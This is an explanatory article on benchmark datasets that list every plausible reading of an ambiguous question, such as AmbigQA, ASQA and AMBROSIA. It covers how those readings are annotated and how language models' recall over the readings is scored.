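# Datasets that record every plausible reading of an ambiguous request, and how many of those readings language models recover

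## What a dataset of several readings records

Researchers test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks list one correct answer per question, but people often ask questions that can mean more than one thing. A smaller group of datasets lists an answer for each meaning, so researchers can count how many of the meanings a model finds.

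A reading (many papers write "interpretation") is a plausible way of understanding a request that leads to its own answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" This question has two readings because it doesn't specify which film. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. Single-reference scoring compares an answer with one recorded reading, even where the wording allows others. If a benchmark lists only Holloway, a model that answers "Scarlett Johansson" gets zero, the same score it would get for naming an actor who was in neither film.

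Grading against only one reading can reject many acceptable answers. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) gave several models 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries with all the answers its annotators could find. They graded each output twice, once against a single target reading and once against all the accepted readings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the target on 39.0% of the questions and matched some accepted reading on 84.0%, so about three quarters of the answers marked wrong against the target were acceptable under another reading. For the newer GPT-5-mini, the two figures were 36.0% and 77.0%. Picking the target at random, instead of taking the most specific reading, changed the ratio very little.

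Scoring against a single reference can also overstate a model's accuracy, which worries Wang and colleagues more than understating it. Their dataset has 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers. Meta's operating income for 2023, for instance, was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The dataset labels one answer "default", for what a non-expert would assume, and the other "intended". Given a passage containing both answers, GPT-4o matched the default 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1%. A benchmark that recorded only the default answers would have scored it about three times as high as one that recorded only the intended answers.

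Some of those labels look odd. In the Meta example the default is the segment figure, though most people asking about Meta's income would surely mean the whole company. But Wang and colleagues did check how people would answer, by having five annotators read each question with its passage and record the answer they would treat as correct. The annotators chose the default 66% of the time, all five agreed on 93% of the items, and they rarely noticed that a second answer was defensible. People also settle on one reading, so a benchmark with one answer per question records only the reading they chose.

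A model's dominant reading is the one it produces by default when a request has several valid readings. Returning only that reading is called collapse. Single-reference scoring compares the model's answer with one recorded reading, so a model that always collapses can score very well or very badly, depending on whether its dominant reading is the recorded one.

### How the problem came to light

Much of the early evidence uses questions from *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of real, anonymised queries to the Google search engine. Each annotator saw a query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked the answer on that page or marked that the page had none. Each training question has one annotation, and each development and test question has five. NQ-Open is a version of the dataset in which a system must answer without being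 given the page.

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) compared the five annotations for each NQ-Open test question pair by pair and found that the answers agreed only 49.2% of the time. They attributed this largely to ambiguous questions.

That figure may understate agreement, because Min and colleagues compared the answers as strings of characters, and two annotators who gave the same answer in different words could count as disagreeing. It is unclear how often this happens between annotators, but it happens a lot between models and reference answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) collected 493 correct model answers that string matching had rejected, and more than half meant the same as the reference (for example, "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar"). There is also an error in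 the other direction, because all the annotators of a question worked from one Wikipedia page and could miss the same readings. Somebody looking at a page about the 1967 *Jungle Book* has no particular reason to think of Scarlett Johansson, so even perfect agreement among five such annotators would not show that the question has only one reading.

Manual reviews of errors also repeatedly found ambiguity. *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) examined 50 questions that two search-based systems had both got wrong, and traced about 16% of these errors to ambiguous queries and 14% to annotation problems. One of the ambiguous queries was "What is the population of New York City?", which doesn't specify a year. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), an analysis of a contest between question-answering systems, sampled questions for which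 human raters had accepted an answthat differed from the recorded one. About 20% of those questions had an ambiguous reference to an entity or event.

The contest's raters did not agree very well on what counts as ambiguous. Their annotations of ambiguity matched 61.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 22.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement this low is a reason to be a little suspicious of any dataset that presents its list of readings as settled.

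### How annotators write a reading down

An input's reference set is the set of readings that a dataset records as valid for it, with their answers. The reference set for the Jungle Book question contains two readings. If an annotator writes down only the two names, it is unclear which name belongs to which film, so most datasets of this kind also store something that specifies each reading.

AmbigQA pairs each answer with a disambiguating rewrite, a version of the question changed just enough that only one reading remains. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" goes with Holloway, and the same question about the 2016 film goes with Johansson.

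Tang and colleagues consider such a rewrite valid if it has exactly one correct answer and that answer is also correct for the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has one correct answer but is not a valid rewrite, because the original question was about the snake. The researchers treat two rewrites as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, so asking about "Kaa in Disney's 1967 film" does not add a third reading.

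Let *W* be the set of valid answers to the original question, and suppose the valid rewrites are grouped by answer. Each group corresponds to exactly one member of *W*. If every valid answer has at least one rewrite, each member of *W* also corresponds to exactly one group, so there are as many answers as groups. Counting answers is more convenient because answers are much easier to compare than meanings.

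This convenient approach misses ambiguity that doesn't change the answer. If Holloway had voiced the snake in both films, the question would have had one answer and counted as unambiguous, even though a listener still could not have told which film the speaker meant.

Other datasets use sentences instead of questions. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, the model is given two sentences and labels the second as entailed by the first, contradicted by it, or left open ("neutral"). If a sentence is ambiguous, more than one label can be correct. In the made-up pair "Anna saw the man with the telescope" and "Anna used a telescope", the label is entailment if Anna looked through the telescope and neutral if the man was carrying it. The AmbiEnt dataset records the full set of labels for each pair, with linguists' rewrite of the ambiguous sentence for each label.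 Here, the rewrites could be "Anna saw the man through the telescope" and "Anna saw the man who was carrying the telescope".

When the task is to turn a request into a database query, a dataset can record each reading as a query. AMBROSIA, a dataset of deliberately ambiguous questions, includes the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives simplified versions of the two queries for this request in SQL, the standard database language. One selects films where `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`, so the budget applies to both genres. Without the brackets, the budget applies only to thrillers, because SQL evaluates AND before OR.

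The scorer can run the model's query and compare the results with those of each recorded query, so nobody has to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing. The comparison could still fail if queries for different readings return the same results. For example, if every horror film in the database cost 20 million, both queries would return the same films.

### Lists, disputed facts and mistakes

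An input can have several answers without having several readings. "Who did Brazil lose to at the 2014 World Cup?" is a list question with one reading and a two-part answer, Germany and the Netherlands. A model that answers only "Germany" has left out part of the answer to that reading, which is a different failure from missing a reading altogether, as a model does when it overlooks the 2016 *Jungle Book*.

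*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for distinguishing ambiguous questions from those that simply have many valid answers. A question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. "How should I organize my desk?" is not ambiguous, because the many possible suggestions are all compatible. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous either, because "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct. The test seems right for cases like these, and it explains why variety in a model's answers is a poor sign of ambiguity.

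Lee and colleagues' test does less well when sources disagree about a fact. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a set of questions from contradictions between web pages. One site gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. Because the dates exclude each other, anyone who accepted both as valid answers would have to call the question ambiguous under the test. Yet the question has only one reading, and a rewrite could separate the dates only by naming the source. Pan and colleagues distinguish their questions from AmbigQA's in the same way, since all the answers to one of theirs concern the same attribute of the same subject. A model might also leave out 27 August for the good reason that the date is wrong.

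Annotators also make plain mistakes. AmbigQA listed July 1974 as the filming date of the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* movie. Tang and colleagues corrected this to July–August 1973 when they reviewed a selection of the questions by hand. A model that gave the right date would have lost credit under the original annotation for a reading it had found.

In the EfficientQA analysis, 20% of the sampled questions had ambiguous references, about 5% were vague or open-ended enough to have many distinct answers, and between 2% and 6% had an incorrect reference answer. These estimates are very loose because the sample had only 50 questions, but ambiguity doesn't look like a minor problem.

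### Answering, listing and asking

A model that gets the Jungle Book question can choose one film and answer for it, enumerate (list several readings or answers in one response), or ask the user which film they mean. Saparina and Lapata point out that asking requires an extra turn from the user, while a flowing paragraph that covers every reading tends to be wordy and to make it unclear which answer goes with which reading. They prefer a list with each answer next to its reading.

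Recall over readings is the share of the reference set that a model's output covers. A model that lists both actors scores 100%, and one that chooses only Holloway or only Johansson scores 50%. A model that asks "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" scores 0% because its reply contains no answer, although it has clearly found both readings.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested GPT-5-mini in a setting with passages to read but no user to question. The model kept asking for details anyway, and scored 0.0% against both the default answers and the intended ones. Once the researchers spelled out the intended reading, it got 95.4% right.

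A real output can fit more than one kind of response. On the AmbigQA questions, GPT-4o matched the target reading 39.0% of the time and some other valid reading 65.5% of the time. These figures add up to more than the 84.0% of answers that matched any reading, so about a fifth of its answers must have been counted as matching two or more. Perhaps the model also answered a second reading in those cases, or perhaps the grading was lenient.

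So recall is a good measure of how well a model lists readings, but it measures choosing one only crudely and doesn't measure asking for clarification. The 50% score for naming Holloway alone is hard to interpret. The model may not have learned who voiced the snake in 2016, or it may have learned both answers and left out the second as unnecessary, as a person might in conversation. With a less clear-cut question, the missing reading might be one that the annotators should not have recorded.

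## How recall over readings is scored

To compute recall over readings, a scorer has to decide which of a model's answers match which recorded readings, and how to treat answers that match none. These rules differ between datasets, so the same output can get quite different scores.

### AmbigQA's formula

In AmbigQA, a system must output a list of pairs, each containing a disambiguating rewrite and its answer. The *AmbigQA/AmbigNQ README* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), the guide to the released data, gives a sample output for a question about the founding of New York City. One rewrite is about the founding under Dutch protection (answer: 1624), and the other is about the change to an English name (answer: 1664). A system can also submit answers without rewrites, in which case the scoring script computes only the answer score.

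Suppose a system outputs $m$ pairs and the reference set contains $n$. Let $x_i$ be the rewrite in the system's pair number $i$ and $y_i$ its answer, and let $\bar{x}_j$ be recorded rewrite number $j$. Each recorded answer is a set $\bar{Y}_j$ of acceptable wordings, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and no wording belongs to two recorded answers. The correctness of pair $i$ is

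$$c_i = \max_{1 \le j \le n} \; \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in \bar{Y}_j\,] \; f(x_i, \bar{x}_j)$$

The term in brackets equals 1 if the system's answer is an acceptable wording of recorded answer $j$, and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ measures how similar the two rewrites are on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair with a wrong answer therefore scores 0 however good its rewrite, and a pair with a right answer but a poor rewrite scores only slightly higher.

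Precision is the average correctness of the $m$ pairs, and recall is the same sum divided by $n$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. Here it simplifies to twice the sum of the $c_i$, divided by $m + n$.

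F1 comes in three versions, which differ only in $f$. In the first, answers-only version, $f$ is always 1, so the rewrites don't affect the score. The second uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many short word sequences two texts share. The third uses EDIT-F1, which compares only the changes that each rewrite makes to the original question.

BLEU can score a rewrite too highly because any rewrite repeats most of the original question. For example, suppose the original question is "Who made the play the crucible?", the recorded rewrite is "Who wrote the play the crucible?", and a system outputs "Who made the play the crucible in 2012?" The system's rewrite shares a long run of words with the recorded one, which raises its BLEU score. But the recorded rewrite removes "made" and adds "wrote", while the system's adds "in" and "2012". EDIT-F1 is 0 because they have no edits in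 common. That seems right, since the system's question is about a particular production and not about the author.

EDIT-F1 can also score a good rewrite too low. Suppose the original question is "When does the new family guy season come out?" and the recorded rewrite is "When does family guy season 16 come out?", which removes "the" and "new" and adds "16". A system that writes "When does the new family guy season 16 come out?" makes only one of these three edits. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its EDIT-F1 is 0.5, even though its rewrite clearly specifies the season. A low EDIT-F1 alone therefore doesn't show that a system missed a reading.

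### Three systems and one question

AmbigQA records three answers to the *Family Guy* question, which doesn't specify a season: 27 September 2015 for season 14, 25 September 2016 for season 15 and 1 October 2017 for season 16. Suppose system A gives one right date, system B gives all three right dates and three wrong ones, and system C gives two right dates. With answers-only scoring, each $c_i$ is 1 or 0, so their sum is the number of right dates.

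| | A: one right | B: three right, three wrong | C: two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/1 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| At least one found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full coverage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact set match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"At least one found" is 1 if any of the system's answers matches a recorded one. Full coverage is 1 only if the system finds every recorded answer, and extra answers don't affect it. Exact set match is the strictest score because it also allows no extra answers. Averaging each score over many questions gives a percentage.

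C has the highest F1 and B has the highest full coverage, so which system looks better depends on the score. A small change in the number of wrong dates can also reverse the F1 ranking. If B had given only one wrong date, its F1 would have been 6/7, or 0.86, ahead of C, but with two it would have been 0.75, behind C.

I don't think either ranking is right in general. If B puts a season next to each date, a user who knows which season they want can find the right date and ignore the rest. A list of six dates without seasons, half of them wrong, is of little use to anyone.

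One of B's "wrong" dates could also be correct. Season 17 started on 30 September 2018, and somebody who asked about the new season that summer would have wanted that date, but it isn't in the reference set. Leaving out a valid reading lowers the precision of any system that finds it.

### Finding one reading and finding them all

Full coverage falls quickly as the number of readings grows. If a system finds each reading independently with probability 0.8, its expected recall is 0.8 however many readings there are. The chance of finding all of them is 0.8² = 0.64 with two readings, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four. Ambiguous questions in AmbigQA have 2 to 46 recorded rewrites, and with 46 the chance would be less than 1 in 28,000. A difference in full coverage between two datasets may just reflect the number of readings per question.

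In practice, a model's chances of finding each reading are often far from independent. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) tested several models on their ambiguous database requests and reported both recall and full coverage, which they call AllFound. Some of the requests have an ambiguous quantifier, as in "What activities does each gym offer?", which can mean the activities of each gym separately or the activities that all the gyms share. Every request of this kind has exactly two readings. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had a recall of 41.5% on these requests when the prompt asked for a query for every reading. Its full coverage was 2.9%, compared with the roughly 17% expected if it had found the two readings independently.

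When every question has two readings, recall is halfway between the share of questions with at least one reading found and the share with both found. Llama had 41.5% recall and found both readings for 2.9% of these requests, so it must have found at least one for about 80% (2 × 41.5 − 2.9). It usually found one reading and left out the other, which is how collapse appears in the scores. A model that found both readings of 41.5% of the requests and neither reading of the rest would have the same recall but a different problem.

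An average over a whole dataset can also hide how researchers weighted the questions. AMBROSIA uses micro-averaging, which divides the number of readings found across the dataset by the total number of readings, so questions with more readings count for more. Other researchers compute recall for each question and then average the results. If a model finds both readings of one question and three of the six readings of another, its recall is 5/8, or 62.5%, with micro-averaging and 75% with averaging by question.

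### Deciding whether an answer matches

All these scores depend on deciding whether an answer matches a recorded one. The simplest method is to compare strings, usually after removing differences in capital letters and punctuation. Lists of acceptable wordings help, but Bulian, Buck and colleagues point out in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) that any finite list still underestimates how well systems do. When recall over readings is scored with such a list, a model that gives a correct answer in an unlisted wording is counted as having missed that reading.

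In AmbigQA, Min and colleagues list every acceptable annotation of a question, and each annotation is either a single answer or several question-answer pairs. Two annotations of the same question could therefore differ on whether it is ambiguous. If the scorer uses whichever annotation best fits a system's output, the system could get full recall by giving one right answer to a question for which another annotator recorded four readings.

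Researchers often make string matching less strict by giving partial credit for shared words. Token-level F1 treats each answer as a set of words and computes F1 between the two sets. "Kriseman" gets 0.67 against the reference "Rick Kriseman", because its one word is in the reference but makes up only half of it. This seems reasonable for names, but the answers to different readings of one question are often similar. The dates for seasons 14 and 15 share the word "September", so each would get 0.33 against the other.

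For database queries, the scorer compares results. When Saparina and Lapata built AMBROSIA, they ran the recorded queries and checked that the results were non-empty and that no two readings of a request returned the same rows. A faulty query from a model could still return the right rows by luck. This is more likely with small tables, and AMBROSIA's have three to five rows on average.

A scorer that looks only at query results can also count a reading as missed when the model stated it correctly in words. In their 2025 work on listing several readings with their answers, Saparina and Lapata inspected outputs by hand and found correctly stated readings that the model's query didn't follow, for instance because it added an ID field that nobody had asked for.

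A language model can judge answers written in ordinary language. For Abg-CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, Saparina and Lapata used Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to determine which recorded answers the output covered and which answers in the output matched a recorded one. They also reported a word-overlap score that averages the best match for each recorded answer. This score is called F1, but averaging over the recorded answers makes it behave more like recall.

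Word overlap and the judge can disagree about which model is better. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 comes in an Instruct variant and a Thinking variant, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the ambiguous questions, the Instruct variant had the higher word-overlap score (55.2, against 47.8 for Thinking), but the judge gave the Thinking variant higher recall (66.2% against 63.1%). Perhaps the Thinking variant's answers were wordier, which would lower the overlap without making them wrong. I would trust the judge more here, but with some reservations, because the judge, Qwen3 4B Instruct, was also one of the models tested and could overrate answers phrased like its own.

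### Counting each reading once

AmbigQA's formula, as written, can count the same answer twice towards recall if a system words it in two ways. Suppose "October 1, 2017" and "1 October 2017" are both acceptable wordings for season 16, and a system lists both. Each has a correctness of 1, so recall is 2/3, although the system has found the date of only one of the three seasons. With four wordings of the same date, recall would be 4/3. A scoring script can easily prevent this by counting each recorded answer only once, so published AmbigQA scores may not contain any double counting.

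Saparina and Lapata prevent it in the formula itself, which they also use as a reward in training. They put the similarity between each of the model's answers and each recorded answer into a table, where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the model's answer $i$ to recorded answer $j$. They then consider every way of pairing answers in which no answer on either side appears twice, and choose the pairing $M^*$ with the highest total:

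$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} S_{ij} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j) \in M^*} S_{ij} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j) \in M^*} S_{ij}$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Taking the most similar pair first can miss it. Suppose the first answer has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two recorded answers, and the second has 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. These experiments have at most five answers per question, so a computer could also try every pairing.

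When every similarity is 0 or 1, as with query results, each recorded answer is either found or not, and no match counts twice. With partial credit, a system can still gain from a reading it hasn't found. Suppose the recorded answers are "September 25, 2016" and "September 27, 2015", and a system answers "September 2016" and "September 25". Both answers are incomplete versions of the first date, and each has a token-level F1 of 0.8 against that date and 0.4 against the other. If both could match the first date, recall would be 0.8. One-to-one matching lowers it to 0.6, but a third of that comes from matching the word "September" in the second date, which the system hasn't found.

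### Scoring a paragraph

Answers are harder to count when they are written into a paragraph. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) takes ambiguous questions from AmbigQA but asks for a paragraph that gives every answer and explains how the answers relate. It uses two measures of how many of the recorded readings a paragraph covers.

STR-EM is the share of recorded readings whose short answer appears word for word in the paragraph, regardless of the claim it appears in. For the question of who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, AmbigQA records Rick Kriseman for 2017 and 2013 and Bill Foster for 2009. A model wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017, then added that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017. By this definition, the model gets credit for two of the three readings because Kriseman's name appears, even though it never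 mentioned 2013 and contradicted itself about 2017.

Disambig-F1 is meant to test whether a reader could find the answers. A separate question-answering model, RoBERTa, reads the paragraph and answers each of the recorded rewrites from it. The score is the token-level F1, $\phi$, between its answer $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ and the recorded answer $y_i^{(k)}$, averaged over the $n^{(k)}$ readings of each question $k$ and then over all $N$ questions:

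$$\text{Disambig-F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^{(k)}}\sum_{i=1}^{n^{(k)}} \phi\big(\hat{y}_i^{(k)}, y_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Stelmakh and colleagues warn that both scores measure only recall. They therefore combine Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording a paragraph shares, in the same order, with a paragraph written by a person. Padding and invented readings tend to lower ROUGE-L. The combined score, DR, is the geometric mean of the two:

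$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}$$

With a geometric mean, a system can't make up for a very low score on one part with a high score on the other. A baseline that repeated the question eight times instead of answering it got a ROUGE-L of 15.3 and a Disambig-F1 of 0.2. Its DR, the geometric mean of the two, was 1.5, while an ordinary average would have been almost 8.

The table below compares answers from some of the systems with paragraphs written by people. T5 is a text-generating model from Google. The "human overall" column shows how often the researchers preferred an answer in blind comparisons on 45 questions, with ties counting as half.

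| | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Human overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unedited Wikipedia passage | 196.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
| T5, given one passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| T5, given five passages | 71.6 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| People, given only the question | 73.5 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| People, given the recorded readings | 64.8 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

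The people who had the recorded readings in front of them included almost every answer, but their Disambig-F1 was only 77.4. When humans checked a sample of the same kind of paragraphs, they could answer 94.3% of the rewrites from them. So RoBERTa often missed or garbled an answer that a human could find, and Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the answers to the other readings cause these errors. A paragraph can cover every reading and still score well below 100, but the score ranks systems well. Its correlation with the human check was 99.4, where 100 is perfect.

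DR had a correlation of 95.2 with overall human preference, slightly higher than Disambig-F1's 92.9, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These correlations were calculated from six sets of answers, and the two written by people scored far higher than the others. Among the three systems in the table, T5 with five passages had the highest DR and the lowest human preference. With 45 questions this may be noise, but I wouldn't rely on DR to choose between systems with similar scores.

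### The cost of listing everything

Adding an answer to a list can never lower recall, so a system scored on recall alone is not penalized for listing every answer it can think of. This can work well on ASQA, where an unedited Wikipedia passage scored higher on STR-EM and Disambig-F1 than the paragraph T5 wrote from one passage, mostly because the unedited passage was three times as long. Five unedited passages together reached a Disambig-F1 of about 45, while people who searched for the readings themselves and wrote a short answer scored 39.0.

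A longer list of queries raises recall only if its entries follow different readings. In another test on AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata took a model's five most probable queries for each request and counted how many of the recorded queries were among them. Llama 3 70B's recall on the ambiguous requests was 28.0%, slightly below the 30.7% it reached when the prompt asked for every reading, probably because many of the five queries were variations on its dominant reading. They didn't report precision for these lists because it would have been unfair. A request has at most three recorded queries, so even a perfect list of five could not have scored above 60%.

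Precision penalizes extra answers, but it is hard to interpret on ambiguous questions because an extra answer may come from a valid reading that the annotators missed. Many researchers therefore also test models on unambiguous control questions, which have only one recorded answer. If a model lists $m$ different answers to a control question and one of them is right, its recall is 1 and its precision is $1/m$.

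Suppose half of a test's questions have two readings and the other half are controls with one. A model that always gives one right answer has a recall of 50% on the ambiguous half and perfect scores on the controls. A model that always gives two answers, including all the right ones, has perfect scores on the ambiguous half but a precision of 50% on the controls. Only a model that tells the two kinds of question apart does well on both. AmbigQA's leaderboard has a similar effect, because Min and colleagues require predictions for the whole NQ-Open test set and rank systems on a score that includes questions with a single answer.

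On the Abg-CoQA controls, the large Instruct variant of Qwen3 had a recall of 80.8% and a precision of 42.1% when the prompt told it to look for several readings. These figures are consistent with a model that gives about two answers to a question with only one recorded answer. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. This argument is good where a mistake would be serious and the user can quickly discard the extra readings, but it is weaker for everyday questions, where a model that finds ambiguity in half of them would soon annoy users.

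A control question, which is meant to have only one reading, can also be mislabeled if all its annotators miss the same alternative reading. AMBROSIA reduces this risk by using rewrites of its ambiguous requests as controls, each worded to allow only one reading.

These rewrites also help explain low recall. A model may miss a reading because it can't write the query for it, in which case it would also fail on the rewrite. On requests like the one about the gyms, Llama 3 70B got 90.4% of the rewrites right, so its recall of 41.5% on the ambiguous versions can't be mainly due to poor SQL.

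## Real questions annotated with all their answers

The questions in AmbigQA come from people who wanted answers, so the dataset can be used to measure how often ambiguity occurs naturally. Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find every plausible answer in the English Wikipedia. They named the task AmbigQA and the dataset AmbigNQ, but many later papers call both AmbigQA.

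### Two workers and a validator

In the first stage, a worker saw a question and a search box for Wikipedia, and could open as many pages as they liked. More than half the time, workers made several searches and opened several pages. The annotators of Natural Questions had each worked from a single page, so these workers had a better chance of noticing that a film has a remake or that two people share a name.

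A worker who found more than one answer wrote a minimal rewrite of the question for each. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" has two answers. According to Wikipedia, the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. The dataset has one rewrite for the Odeon premiere and another for the cinema release.

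Questions like "When does the new Family Guy season come out?" have a different answer every year. To keep the lists short, Min and colleagues told the workers to cover at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. Season 17, which started later in 2018, is therefore missing from that question's reference set. Workers could skip questions that were badly formed, too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?"

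Each development and test question went to two workers. If their answers matched exactly, as they did for 37% of the questions, there was no validation. Otherwise, a validator saw both lists of answers and the pages the workers had read, and could also search Wikipedia. The validator marked each list as correct or incorrect, or combined the valid answers from both into a new list. The 10,036 training questions had only one worker each and no validator, so their reference sets are probably less complete.

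### How often the questions were ambiguous

Questions with more than one answer make up 47% of the training set, about 51% of the development set and 56% of the test set. In the development set, 49% of questions have one answer, 23% two, 14% three and 13% four or more.

The test set's figure is higher partly because of how researchers built NQ-Open. They kept a question if at least one annotator had found a short answer. Development questions had one annotator and test questions had five, so a question that an annotator would answer half the time had a 50% chance of getting into the development set and a 97% chance of getting into the test set. As a result, the test set has more difficult questions, and 56% can't be taken as the rate for Google queries in general.

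Min and colleagues also sorted 100 questions from the development set by type of ambiguity. Some questions fit more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What is ambiguous | Share | Example | Recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In what season do Meredith and Derek get married in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| Which property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it |
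| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | One date for each of three seasons |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British PM and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill (PM), Victor Hope (viceroy) |

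Not all of these are ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' test. The question about the Quit India movement is a list question with one reading, and a group and its lead singer can both sing the same song, so those answers don't conflict. A stricter definition would lower the share of ambiguous questions, but probably not by much, since the three most common categories mostly contain conflicting answers.

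It is also unclear how many of the recorded readings anyone would have meant. Hardly anyone who asks when a film came out wants the date of its London premiere. The figure of over half measures how often a careful search of Wikipedia finds more than one defensible answer. People given just one of those answers would probably be misled less often than that.

Still, a tiny sample suggests that most of the ambiguity is real. Min and colleagues inspected some of their best system's outputs and found 15 questions for which it had given one right answer and left out the others. In 4 of the 15, the answer was arguably the most likely one, for instance because it named a song's famous performer and not its obscure writer. In the other 11, they saw no good reason to prefer one answer over the rest.

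The dataset may also understate ambiguity, because the workers could skip the most ambiguous questions and NQ-Open had already left out questions for which nobody found a short answer. People also ask chatbots for advice, plans and code, and AmbigQA contains no evidence on how often those requests are ambiguous.

### What people miss when they search

Two workers given the same question often gave different answers. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's list against the other's on the development set, the answers-only F1 averaged 60.8. Since 37% of the pairs matched exactly and so scored 100, the remaining pairs must have averaged about 38.

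Some of the disagreement was only apparent. For another 39% of the questions, the lists differed but the validator accepted both, as could happen when two workers copied slightly different phrases for the same answer. In the remaining 24%, one worker had missed an answer that the other found or had included an invalid one, even though both were careful and paid to find every reading.

People agreed much more when judging answers that somebody else had found than when proposing answers themselves. Two of the paper's authors repeated 50 of the validations, and their lists had an average F1 of 89.0 against the validators' lists.

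The 89.0 is therefore weak evidence that the reference sets are complete. If both workers overlooked a reading, the validator could have found it only through a separate search. Validators earned $0.15 per question, compared with $0.75 for the workers, so they had little reason to search for long. The authors who repeated the validations could easily have overlooked the same reading without lowering their agreement with the validators.

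One check compared AmbigNQ's answers with answers from outside the project, in NQ-Open. For 29.4% of the development questions, AmbigNQ's answers don't include the NQ-Open answer. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these questions and judged their own answers correct in 92% of them. Often the two datasets worded the same answer differently, and in 22% of the cases the NQ-Open answer was wrong. For example, NQ-Open names John Fitch as the first person in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but Thomas Edison entered in 1973 and Fitch in 2006. In the remaining 8%, AmbigNQ had missed a valid answer.

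If that rate holds for all the mismatches, the check finds missing answers in only about 2% of the development questions. But it can find a missing answer only if the NQ-Open answer pointed to it, and most development questions have just one NQ-Open annotation. The check would miss any reading that nobody looked for in either project.

Asking a language model to look for missing readings may not help much. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled 76% of the questions with several recorded answers as ambiguous, but also 52% of those with only one. The workers may have missed readings of some of those single-answer questions. But GPT-4.1 also labeled 52% of the disambiguating rewrites as ambiguous, even though people had written them to have only one reading. It seems more likely that the model labels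 too many questions as ambiguous than that half of the rewrites failed.

### The systems of 2020

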